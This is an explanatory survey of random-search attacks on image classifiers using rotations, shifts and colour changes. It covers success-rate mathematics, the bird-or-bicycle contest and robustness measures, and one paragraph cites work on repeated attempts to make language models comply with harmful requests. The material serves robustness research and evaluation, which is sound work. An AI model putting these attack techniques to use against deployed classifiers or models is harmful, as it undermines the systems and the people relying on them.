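# Random search as an attack for unrestricted adversarial examples: rotations, translations, colour shifts and other low-dimensional changes

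## Adversarial examples beyond small pixel changes

Random search is a simple way to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong although people get them right. With images, the attacker rotates, shifts or recolours a picture by a random amount, checks the model's answer and tries again. Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began around 2013 and has mostly dealt with faint noise added to the pixels. A rotation or colour shift can change nearly every pixel by a large amount and still leave a picture that people recognise at once, so it falls outside the usual definition of a small change.

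An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives a colour picture as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32×32 image from the common test set CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most probable one. The loss is a single number, calculated from these probabilities and the correct label, that measures how badly the model does on a picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over many labelled pictures, while an attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

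*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as a changed picture x' that looks similar to the original x but gets a different label from the classifier. Running the model is enough to check the labels, but similarity is harder to check because it depends on human perception, for which nobody has an exact formula. Most of the field uses a distance between pixel values instead.

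### The norm-bounded setting

A norm-bounded attack has the form

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, a grid of numbers the same size as the picture, and ε is a fixed limit on its size. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation as a single number. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that change. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. A typical limit is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which means no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

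Under this convention, a small enough ε ensures that x' looks like x and keeps the same correct label, so nobody has to inspect the results. Research groups that use the same norm and limit can also compare their numbers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to such small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved after more than a decade of work.

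Two images can look alike and still be far apart in pixel distance, even though images within a small enough distance of each other do look alike. For example, a 32 by 32 greyscale image might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, a person sees the same stripes, but all 1,024 pixels change by the full range. The L∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255, and the L2 distance is √1,024 = 32. No two images of that size can be further apart. By comparison, noise that changes every pixel by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.

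Wider stripes reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. If each stripe is four pixels wide, the same shift changes only one column in four and the L2 distance falls to 16, but the L∞ distance is still 1. Ordinary photographs are more like the wide stripes, because neighbouring pixels are mostly similar and the large changes occur along sharp edges. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots the L2 and L∞ distances for a shifted handwritten digit and notes that rotations can also be large in every such norm while a person sees almost no difference.

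Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, illustrate the mismatch with two changes to a six-pixel image: shifting it by one pixel and turning it slightly greyer all over. The shift is the larger change by L∞, but the greying is larger by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far. They therefore limited the size of the change by Wasserstein distance instead of a pixel norm. With a limit equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, their attack cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. Pixel norms can also understate a visible change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that erasing a few important edges may change an image little in pixel distance but greatly change what people see.

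### Two meanings of "unrestricted"

Other researchers dropped the limit on pixel distance and called the resulting attacks "unrestricted", a term they have used in both a broad and a narrow sense.

In the broad sense, an unrestricted adversarial example is any image whose label people agree on and the classifier gets wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines the set of such images as those x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier and o is an "oracle" that represents human judgement. The image doesn't have to be a modified version of an existing one, so a new photograph or a computer rendering can qualify. Norm-bounded adversarial examples are a subset, because people and the classifier label them differently too.

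In the narrow sense of "unrestricted", the attacker starts from a given picture and applies a transformation that should preserve its content, such as a rotation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way, contrasting "restricted" attacks, which have a limit ε on the perturbation, with "unrestricted" ones such as rotations, translations and deformations. The name is a little misleading, because these attacks usually limit the transformation, for example its angle and offsets, instead of δ. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width or height. Random-search attacks on classifiers are mostly unrestricted in this narrow sense.

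Neither version replaced the norm-bounded problem as the main focus of research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier workshop version of their position paper, that unrestricted attacks have "seen some study" but that the vast majority of research kept the norm limit. Much of the field has since moved to language models, where attackers are usually allowed to enter any text.

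### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues based a contest on the broad definition, partly because a defence against small changes to all pixels does not protect against small rotations. They wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake on any input, and they chose the task of telling a bird from a bicycle, which people find trivial.

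*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The classifier would have to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that it could not abstain on everything. It could abstain on any attacker's picture, but a single confident error would break the defence. Attackers would receive the code and the trained model, and could submit photographs, 3D renderings, composites, the output of generative models or any other kind of picture.

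The organisers needed people to label the submissions because there was no original picture to supply the correct label. At least three people would judge each image, and it would not count if any of them was unsure. The bird or bicycle also had to be whole, unobstructed and real. Toys and paintings were not allowed, but photorealistic renderings were. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days and the other half to attackers.

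Before opening the contest proper, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, whose sizes they listed in their code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*:

- 1,000 images from SPSA, a method that estimates the gradient of the loss from the model's output probabilities and keeps the perturbation under an L∞ limit;
- 100 images from the boundary attack, which moves along the border between two labels in search of a point close to the original in L2 distance;
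- 1,000 images from a spatial attack, which tries a grid of rotations and shifts.

The leaderboard gives the share of images each model labelled correctly at 80% coverage, meaning the model could abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Entry | Date | Clean images | Spatial grid | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
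| Undefended network, trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The spatial attack did the least damage to both undefended networks, perhaps partly because of the task. Birds and bicycles look so different that a modest rotation seldom makes a network mistake one for the other, whereas a classifier with hundreds of labels has many similar classes to confuse. The spatial attack is not always the weakest, though. In a parallel warm-up on two classes of handwritten digits, a network that Google Brain had trained against norm-bounded attacks kept 19.6% accuracy under SPSA and 0% under the spatial grid.

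The full contest seems never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020 in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's front page, the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and were "preparing to launch" the full version. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, and a directory entry for *unrestricted adversarial examples* from December 2025 shows nothing later. The perfect score on the leaderboard therefore covers 2,100 images from three attacks that the defenders knew in advance. Brown and colleagues had expected defences to overfit to those attacks. Nobody found out how the winning model would have performed against people free to submit any picture of a bird. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate, later competition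 with a similar name.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change the input to raise the loss fastest. With score access, the attacker can only send inputs, one per query, and read the probabilities the model returns. With label-only access, each query returns only the winning label. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes a 2018 competition in which attackers had label-only access.

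The bird-or-bicycle rules allowed attackers white-box access, but none of the warm-up attacks needs it. SPSA uses the model's scores, and the boundary attack uses its labels. A search over rotations and shifts also needs only labels, because it just has to check whether each answer is wrong, though scores help to rank the failed attempts.

How easily a defender can defeat an attack with a trick depends partly on how the attack uses its access to the model. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately worthless defence, a few lines long, that added random noise to each input and rounded the output probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. The rounding left SPSA with no gradient to estimate, and the noise kept shifting the decision boundary that the boundary attack follows. Both attacks failed, although the underlying model was no better than before. The defence could not disrupt the spatial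 attack in these ways, because that attack tries one rotation and shift after another without following a gradient or a boundary.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. If the only labels are bird and bicycle, the two goals coincide because each image has only one wrong label. In the standard ImageNet task, which has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels. Every transformation that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the untargeted one, so random search can never find a targeted attack more easily than an untargeted one.

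### Transformations with a few parameters

Rotations, colour shifts and changes of pose all fit one formula:

x' = T(x; θ), with θ in Θ.

T is the type of transformation, θ is the short list of numbers that fixes one instance of it (the transformation parameters), and Θ is the attack space, the set of values that the attacker may use. For the spatial attack of Engstrom and colleagues, θ has three entries: an angle φ, a horizontal offset a and a vertical offset b. If (u, v) is the position of a pixel measured from the centre of the image, T moves it to

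u' = u cos φ − v sin φ + a,
v' = u sin φ + v cos φ + b.

On CIFAR-10, they let φ range from −30 to 30 degrees and each offset from −3 to 3 pixels. The attacker searches these ranges for a θ at which the classifier mislabels T(x; θ) or, with access to scores, for the θ that gives the highest loss. Other transformations need similarly few parameters. A uniform shift in hue needs one, and *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) counts six for affine transformations, which add stretching and shearing to rotation and translation. For a three-dimensional object, T is a rendering program and θ holds the object's position and the camera's viewing angles.

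Like ε, the ranges in Θ are meant to limit changes so that the original label stays correct. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a classifier that labels it 9 is correct. Experiments are needed to find how far each range can extend before people stop seeing the same object.

Norm-bounded attacks also fit the formula, with T(x; δ) = x + δ, but they have as many parameters as the picture has values. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Engstrom and colleagues give for ImageNet, has 268,203. A rotation with a shift takes three parameters at either size. Trial and error can cover three ranges quite thoroughly, which is hopeless with thousands. However, varying three parameters can produce only a tiny part of all the pictures that people would give the same label as x, and if the classifier labels every picture in that part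 correctly, the attack will fail however long the search runs.

Generative attacks also go beyond small pixel changes, but they search a much larger space. Song and colleagues trained a network to turn a class label and a vector of random numbers into a new image, then optimised that vector until the classifier misclassified the image. Because the images were not made from labelled originals, the researchers had five people label each one and used the majority vote as the correct label.

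## How random search attacks a classifier

A rotation combined with a shift takes only three numbers, so an attacker can try random values and see what the model does. For a picture x with correct label y, the procedure is:

1. Choose a type of transformation T and a range for each of its parameters. Together, the ranges make up the attack space Θ.
2. Draw a random value for each parameter from its range. These values form θ.
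3. Compute the changed picture x' = T(x; θ).
4. Send x' to the model and read the answer.
5. If the label is wrong, stop and keep x'. If it is right, go back to step 2, unless the budget of k queries has run out.

An attacker who can see the model's probabilities may prefer to use all k draws and keep the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues call this worst-of-k. With k = 1 it is a single random change, and as k grows it approaches an exhaustive grid search. It takes more queries than stopping at the first error but finds a more damaging image, which is useful for training a model on its own worst cases.

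The draw with the highest loss does not always cause an error. Suppose that for one draw the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.30 and seven other labels 0.10 each. The model still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.20. For another draw, it gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55. The model is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who compares only losses would keep the first draw, even though only the second causes an error. The attacker can instead rank every wrong answer above every right one, or use the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label and is negative only when the model is wrong. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used this margin for an attack on pixel values.

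### Ranges, feedback and budget

Attackers usually draw each parameter uniformly, so a rotation of 28 degrees is as likely as one of 2 degrees. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wanted to change the colourfulness of their pictures as little as possible, so they started with a range of zero for that parameter and widened it after every draw. Their search stops at the first misclassified image, so it tends to return a mild change when one is enough.

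The numbered procedure works even if the model returns only a label. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct label either, and can instead compare each answer with the model's answer on the original picture, as Hosseini and Poovendran did. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, adds a case between label-only access and scores for every label, in which the model returns scores for only the few most likely labels. This case is common in real services.

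Published attacks use from ten draws per picture (Engstrom and colleagues) to 1,000 (Hosseini and Poovendran). Suya and colleagues note that a provider may limit the rate of queries or charge for them, and that an attacker may want to avoid suspicion. But an attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware can query it without limit. With uniform draws, no draw depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can prepare all k pictures in advance and send them as one batch.

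### One transformation for a whole dataset

The procedure above finds a separate θ for each picture. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, instead looked for the one transformation that lowers the model's accuracy most across a set of pictures. They repeatedly drew a transformation, applied it to every picture, measured the accuracy and kept the transformation with the lowest accuracy so far.

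Volpi and Murino's transformations were sequences of simple operations, such as raising the contrast or strengthening the red channel. Each operation at each intensity counted as a separate option, which gave 211 options and 211³, or about 9.4 million, possible sequences of three. They tested small networks that read handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. Using 1,000 test images and 10,000 random sequences, they found sequences that cut accuracy to 16.0% on average over six networks. The search did not check whether people could still read the digits. They relied on short sequences of mild operations to keep the digits readable, and acknowledged that a proper formulation would include the check.

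A shared transformation can never cause more errors than the best separate choice for each picture from the same attack space, because the separate choices could all be that same transformation. However, an attacker can try a shared transformation on new pictures without searching again, and it also shows a developer conditions in which the model fails in general. Each draw in the search takes one query per picture, so 10,000 draws on 1,000 pictures take ten million queries.

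### Independent draws and gradual improvement

In optimisation, "random search" often means a procedure that starts from one candidate, adds a small random change, keeps the result only if it improves the objective, and repeats from the best candidate so far. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this procedure to Rastrigin in 1963. In Rastrigin's original scheme, each change had a fixed length and a random direction. Attacks with rotations and colour shifts usually sample at random inside the allowed region instead. A footnote in *Square Attack* distinguishes the two methods.

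Gradual improvement uses what earlier queries revealed, but it needs feedback that shows which of two failed candidates is better. If the model returns only labels and classifies both candidates correctly, the attacker can't tell. The method can also get stuck where every small change lowers the loss, even if a distant θ would fool the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a smooth objective and suitable random changes, the search reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, but such a point may be only a local optimum. Independent draws can't get stuck in this way, but they make no use of earlier results.

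Volpi and Murino compared independent draws with a genetic algorithm, which builds on earlier results. It kept ten sequences at a time, favoured those that lowered accuracy most, spliced pairs together and replaced each operation with a random one 10% of the time. After 1,000 evaluations it had cut average accuracy to 12.2%, whereas 10,000 independent draws cut it to 16.0%. The classifier's labels were enough to guide the algorithm because accuracy over 1,000 pictures can take many values, even though each answer is only right or wrong.

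### The chance of success

If the draws are independent, the chance of success on one picture depends only on the number of draws and the adversarial fraction p, the probability that a single draw fools the model. If the draws are also uniform, p is the share of the attack space in which the model is wrong. For example, if the attacker may rotate a picture by −30 to 30 degrees and the model fails only between 18 and 30 degrees, the failures cover 12 of the 60 degrees, so p = 0.2.

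One draw fails to fool the model with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Adversarial fraction p | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
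| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from setting (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, the attacker needs roughly 3/p draws. With no limit on queries, the first success takes 1/p draws on average.

Volpi and Murino marked the accuracy level that fewer than 0.1% of random sequences fell below. By the formula, independent draws need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding such a rare failure. The genetic algorithm found one after about 310 evaluations on average.

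The formula needs small changes for some variants. If the range widens from draw to draw, p changes too, and the chance that all k draws fail becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). For a targeted attack, p is the chance that a draw produces the chosen label. If the attacker keeps the draw with the highest loss without checking for errors, the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of success, because the attacker may discard a successful draw. The formula doesn't apply to gradual improvement, because each draw depends on the earlier ones.

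### Why the average over images misleads

The formula applies to one image at a time, and using the test set's average p can give a badly wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard network kept 60.93% accuracy when each test image received one random rotation and shift, so the average p was 0.3907. If every image had that same p, about 0.7% (0.6093^10) would survive ten draws. The measured accuracy under worst-of-10 was 20.13%, nearly thirty times as high. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where 63.39% accuracy after one random draw would predict about 1% after ten, but the measured figure was 47.83%.

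The explanation is that p varies between images. Write s = 1 − p for the probability that an image survives one draw. The accuracy after k draws is the average of s^k over the images, whereas the wrong prediction takes the average of s first and then raises it to the power k. For k above 1, the curve s^k bends upwards between 0 and 1. Jensen's inequality states that, for such a curve, the average of the values is at least the value at the average:

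average of s^k ≥ (average of s)^k.

The two sides are equal only if all images have the same s. When p varies, the prediction from the average therefore always overestimates the attacker's success, and a large gap is evidence that p varies widely.

Suppose that a fifth of the images in a test set never fool the model, and that each of the others has a 50% chance of fooling it on each draw. One draw then leaves an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and ten draws leave 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^10, or 20.1%. These are almost exactly the CIFAR-10 figures, although real images certainly don't divide so sharply into two groups. For each image, Engstrom and colleagues counted how many points on a grid of rotations and shifts fooled the model, and found a more gradual spread. Most images had only a few such points, but for a significant fraction of images at least 20% of the grid points fooled the model.

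The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts with language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that make many attempts at a mathematics problem and attackers who repeatedly try to get a model to comply with a harmful request. For each problem or request, the chance of failing on every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)^k predicts. The average across problems or requests usually improved much more slowly, following a power law.

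The slowdown occurs because easy cases drop out early. After k draws, most images with p well above 1/k have already fooled the model, and the survivors mainly have a smaller p. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of survivors would be 1/(k + 1), so halving it would take about twice as many draws. Ten draws would leave 9.1% of the images, compared with 0.1% if every image had the average p of 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p near zero is about C·p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b). A smaller b means more very hard cases and slower progress. Consistent with this explanation, they found that the failure rate fell faster than a power law on one model, Llama 3 8B, where attackers succeeded on every request within the query budget and so no group of very hard cases slowed the average down.

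To predict the effect of a larger budget, an evaluator should therefore estimate p for each image instead of extrapolating from the average. But if p is far below 1/n, where n is the number of draws, the measured success rate will usually be zero. Schaeffer and colleagues accounted for this by fitting a distribution to the success rates, with an allowance for those too low to measure. In tests on artificial data, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual one, which fits a straight line to the averages on logarithmic scales.

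### What a failed search shows

If each independent draw fools the classifier with probability p, then k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This drops below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is about 3/k for large k. After 1,000 failures, an evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. After ten failures the exact limit is 26%, so draws could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

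"95% confidence" means that if p were above the limit, all k draws would fail less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of the surviving images in a test set have a p below the limit. If 10,000 images each had a p of exactly 3/k, about 500 of them would survive all k draws by chance.

Even when p is small, a model can fail over a sizeable range of transformations. The CIFAR-10 attack space spans 60 degrees of rotation and six pixels of shift along each axis. A block one seventh as wide in each parameter covers more than eight degrees of rotation and almost a pixel of shift along each axis, but takes up only 1/343 of the volume, or just under 0.3%. A model could fail everywhere inside this block and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 random tests.

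In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, ten random draws of rotation and shift left 20.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a grid search over the same ranges left only 2.80%. The draws had therefore missed a rotation and shift that caused a misclassification for at least 86% of the images still classified correctly after them.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. It doesn't cover angles outside the sampled range, and it doesn't bound the success of an attacker who searches in a more directed way. Such an attacker needs only one fooling θ, however small the region around it.

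### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness is the probability that the model stays correct under a random change, which is 1 − p for a single image. A model is worst-case robust on an image if no allowed change fools it. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that a worst-case test only shows whether average-case robustness is below one. Images with p = 0.000001 and p = 0.9 both fail this test.

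Accuracy under k independent draws lies between average-case and worst-case accuracy. It equals average-case accuracy when k = 1 and approaches the share of images with p = 0 as k grows. That limit differs slightly from the true worst case because uniform draws from a continuous range have zero probability of hitting an error that occurs only at one exact angle.

The average case is a natural measure for accidental changes, such as a camera mounted at a slight tilt, if the sampled distribution resembles the real one. For an attacker limited to k random draws, the relevant measure is the average of (1 − p)^k. The worst case matters when the attacker can search more effectively or make enough queries to find very rare errors.

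In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure in between that allows a small rate of failure. An image passes if p is no greater than a tolerance ρ, and the score is the share of images that pass. They argued that judging by the worst case gives too much weight to a few rare changes, and that guarding against all of them lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. For a simplified problem with two overlapping clusters of data points, they proved that this loss shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows if ρ is fixed above zero, but not if ρ = 0.

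Their experiments used random pixel noise with an L∞ limit of 8/255, not rotations. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for standard training, adversarial training on norm-bounded attacks, and their method, which concentrates on the random draws with the highest loss.

| Training | Clean images | Random noise | Pass at ρ = 0.1 | Pass at ρ = 0.01 | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
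| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method of Robey and colleagues scored best at both tolerances and lost little accuracy on clean pictures, but its accuracy under the gradient-based attack was even lower than the standard network's. A model can be correct on at least 99% of random changes for most images and still be wrong on some allowed change to nearly every image. This weakness is serious if an attacker has access to gradients, but much less so if the changes are noise from a cheap sensor.

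Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), use the loss instead of counting errors to define a continuous scale from average to worst-case robustness. They raise the classifier's loss under each random change to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. At q = 1 this gives the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss in the attack space.

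Plain random sampling estimates this measure poorly when q is large. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 99.9% of changes and 10 on the remaining 0.1%. The average loss is about 0.11, but at q = 10 the measure is about 5.0, almost entirely because of the rare changes. About 90% of the time, 100 random draws miss all of them, and the estimate is then 0.1. Rice and colleagues therefore used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method guided by the gradient of the loss, to draw changes more and more often from regions of high loss. Their estimates were much better than those from plain random sampling.

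More recent tests on pixel noise show the same gap between average and worst case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven datasets. On CIFAR-10 images that it initially classified correctly, a standard network stayed correct for 97.64% of random noise draws. Its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong norm-bounded attacks. Training with random noise raised accuracy under random noise to 99.12% but left accuracy under strong attacks near zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 99.63% under random noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

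## Rotations and translations

In early work on rotated and shifted pictures, researchers looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer, instead of using a fixed attack space. They used the size of that transformation to score the classifier. Fawzi and Frossard (2015) did this in *Manitest* for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Engstrom and colleagues credit them with first observing that small rotations and translations can fool neural networks on these two test sets.

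### The smallest transformation that fools a classifier

Finding the mildest transformation requires a measure of how large each transformation is. An angle in degrees and an offset in pixels have different units, so they can't be meaningfully added. L2 pixel distance doesn't work either, because once a white shape on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it further leaves the distance unchanged.

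Fawzi and Frossard measured the length of a path instead. They treated the transformation as a gradual change, added up the small L2 distances between each stage and the next, and took the shortest path from the original to the transformed picture. For a picture x and a classifier f, their score is

Δ(x) = min d(x, T(x; θ)) / ‖x‖₂, over all θ with f(T(x; θ)) ≠ f(x),

where d is the length of the shortest path. A higher score means that the picture can change more before the label does.

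Their algorithm searches for this minimum on a grid of parameter values. It starts from the unchanged picture, queries the classifier at each grid point in order of distance, and stops at the first new label. Neighbouring grid points were half a pixel, 9 degrees or 0.1 in scale apart. The search found a new label for every picture, but it did not limit the size of the transformation, and some pictures needed large changes.

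Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures could have different scores. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a small network lowered its error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7%, but strongly raised its score for combined shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Even so, for pictures with an average score or less, it was hard to distinguish the original from the version that fooled the three-layer network.

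*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) kept this measure of size but replaced the grid with a first-order attack called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool finds and applies the small transformation that brings the picture closest to a change of label. For rotations with shifts on MNIST, it took 3.6 seconds per picture, compared with 23.9 seconds for the grid method, but the transformations it found were about 5% larger on average.

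The greater speed let Kanbak and colleagues test large ImageNet networks. They also applied ten random transformations of equal path length to each picture and counted the errors. Within a family, deeper networks did better on both tests. But the tests did not rank all the networks in the same order, so resistance to random transformations is only a rough guide to resistance to the smallest harmful one.

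### A separate displacement for every pixel

A rotation moves all pixels according to one rule. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) let every pixel move separately, which takes two parameters per pixel: a horizontal and a vertical displacement. The transformation therefore has 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 picture and 178,802 for a 299-by-299-pixel picture.

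To keep the picture recognisable, they added a penalty for neighbouring pixels that move differently. If pixel i moves by (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), the penalty is

the sum of √((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)² + (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)²) over all neighbouring pixels i and j.

Shifting the whole picture incurs no penalty, because all pixels move by the same amount. Bending it slightly incurs a small penalty, and scrambling the pixels incurs a large one. The attack follows the gradient to find displacements that produce a chosen wrong label with a low penalty.

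This targeted attack succeeded in 99.56% of attempts against one CIFAR-10 network and 98.84% against a larger one. Xiao and colleagues also showed people an original ImageNet-style picture beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Random search does not suit this attack space. Drawing 2,048 displacements independently would scramble the picture. The attacker would have to draw smooth patterns of displacement instead, and most of those would not produce the chosen label.

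### A grid of 775 transformations

Engstrom and colleagues searched only over the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and shifts of up to 24 pixels on the larger ImageNet images.

A point 10 pixels to the right of the centre moves to (8.66, 5.00) after a rotation of 30 degrees, and to (11.66, 5.00) after a further shift of 3 pixels. Such positions usually fall between pixels, so the program has to blend neighbouring values, which it does by bilinear interpolation. Suppose that a new pixel comes from a point in the original that lies between four pixels A, B, C and D (top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right), a fraction s of the way across and t of the way down. Its value is

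(1 − s)(1 − t)A + s(1 − t)B + (1 − s)tC + stD.

Under bilinear interpolation, a point a quarter of the way across and halfway down the square between four neighbouring pixels takes 37.5% of its value from each of the two left-hand pixels and 12.5% from each of the two right-hand ones. Parts of the frame that the transformed image no longer covers become black.

The grid search used five evenly spaced values for each offset and 31 for the angle, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10, the offsets are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles run from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of two. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies all 775 versions correctly.

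They ran both the grid and single random draws on a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all standard at the time. They also tested shifts and rotations separately. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Rotation and shift, one random draw | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
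| Rotation and shift, grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Shift only, one random draw | 98.61% | 88.54% | 73.24% |
| Shift only, grid | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Rotation only, one random draw | 95.68% | 75.36% | 67.90% |
| Rotation only, grid | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |

A single random rotation and translation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by nearly 32 percentage points, so such changes would be a concern even without an attacker. The MNIST network's accuracy fell by only 5 points under one random change but by 73 under grid search, so it would look reliable in a test that tried each digit only once.

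The grid can still miss errors, because a network may fail at an angle or offset between two grid points. The true worst-case accuracy over the full ranges is therefore at most the grid figure.

### Rotation compared with translation

Rotation did more damage than translation on all three test sets. The grids contained 31 rotations and 25 shifts, so the number of attempts explains little of the difference. However, Engstrom and colleagues did not match the ranges of rotation and translation on a common scale, such as Fawzi and Frossard's path length, so the rotations may have been larger changes.

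Part of the difference comes from training, because the standard procedure for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet crops each picture at a random position, which amounts to training on shifted pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the random crops, accuracy under the grid of shifts fell from 66.17% to 46.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.42% to 45.17% on ImageNet. Accuracy under the grid of rotations fell less, from 24.71% to 18.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.98% to 34.17% on ImageNet.

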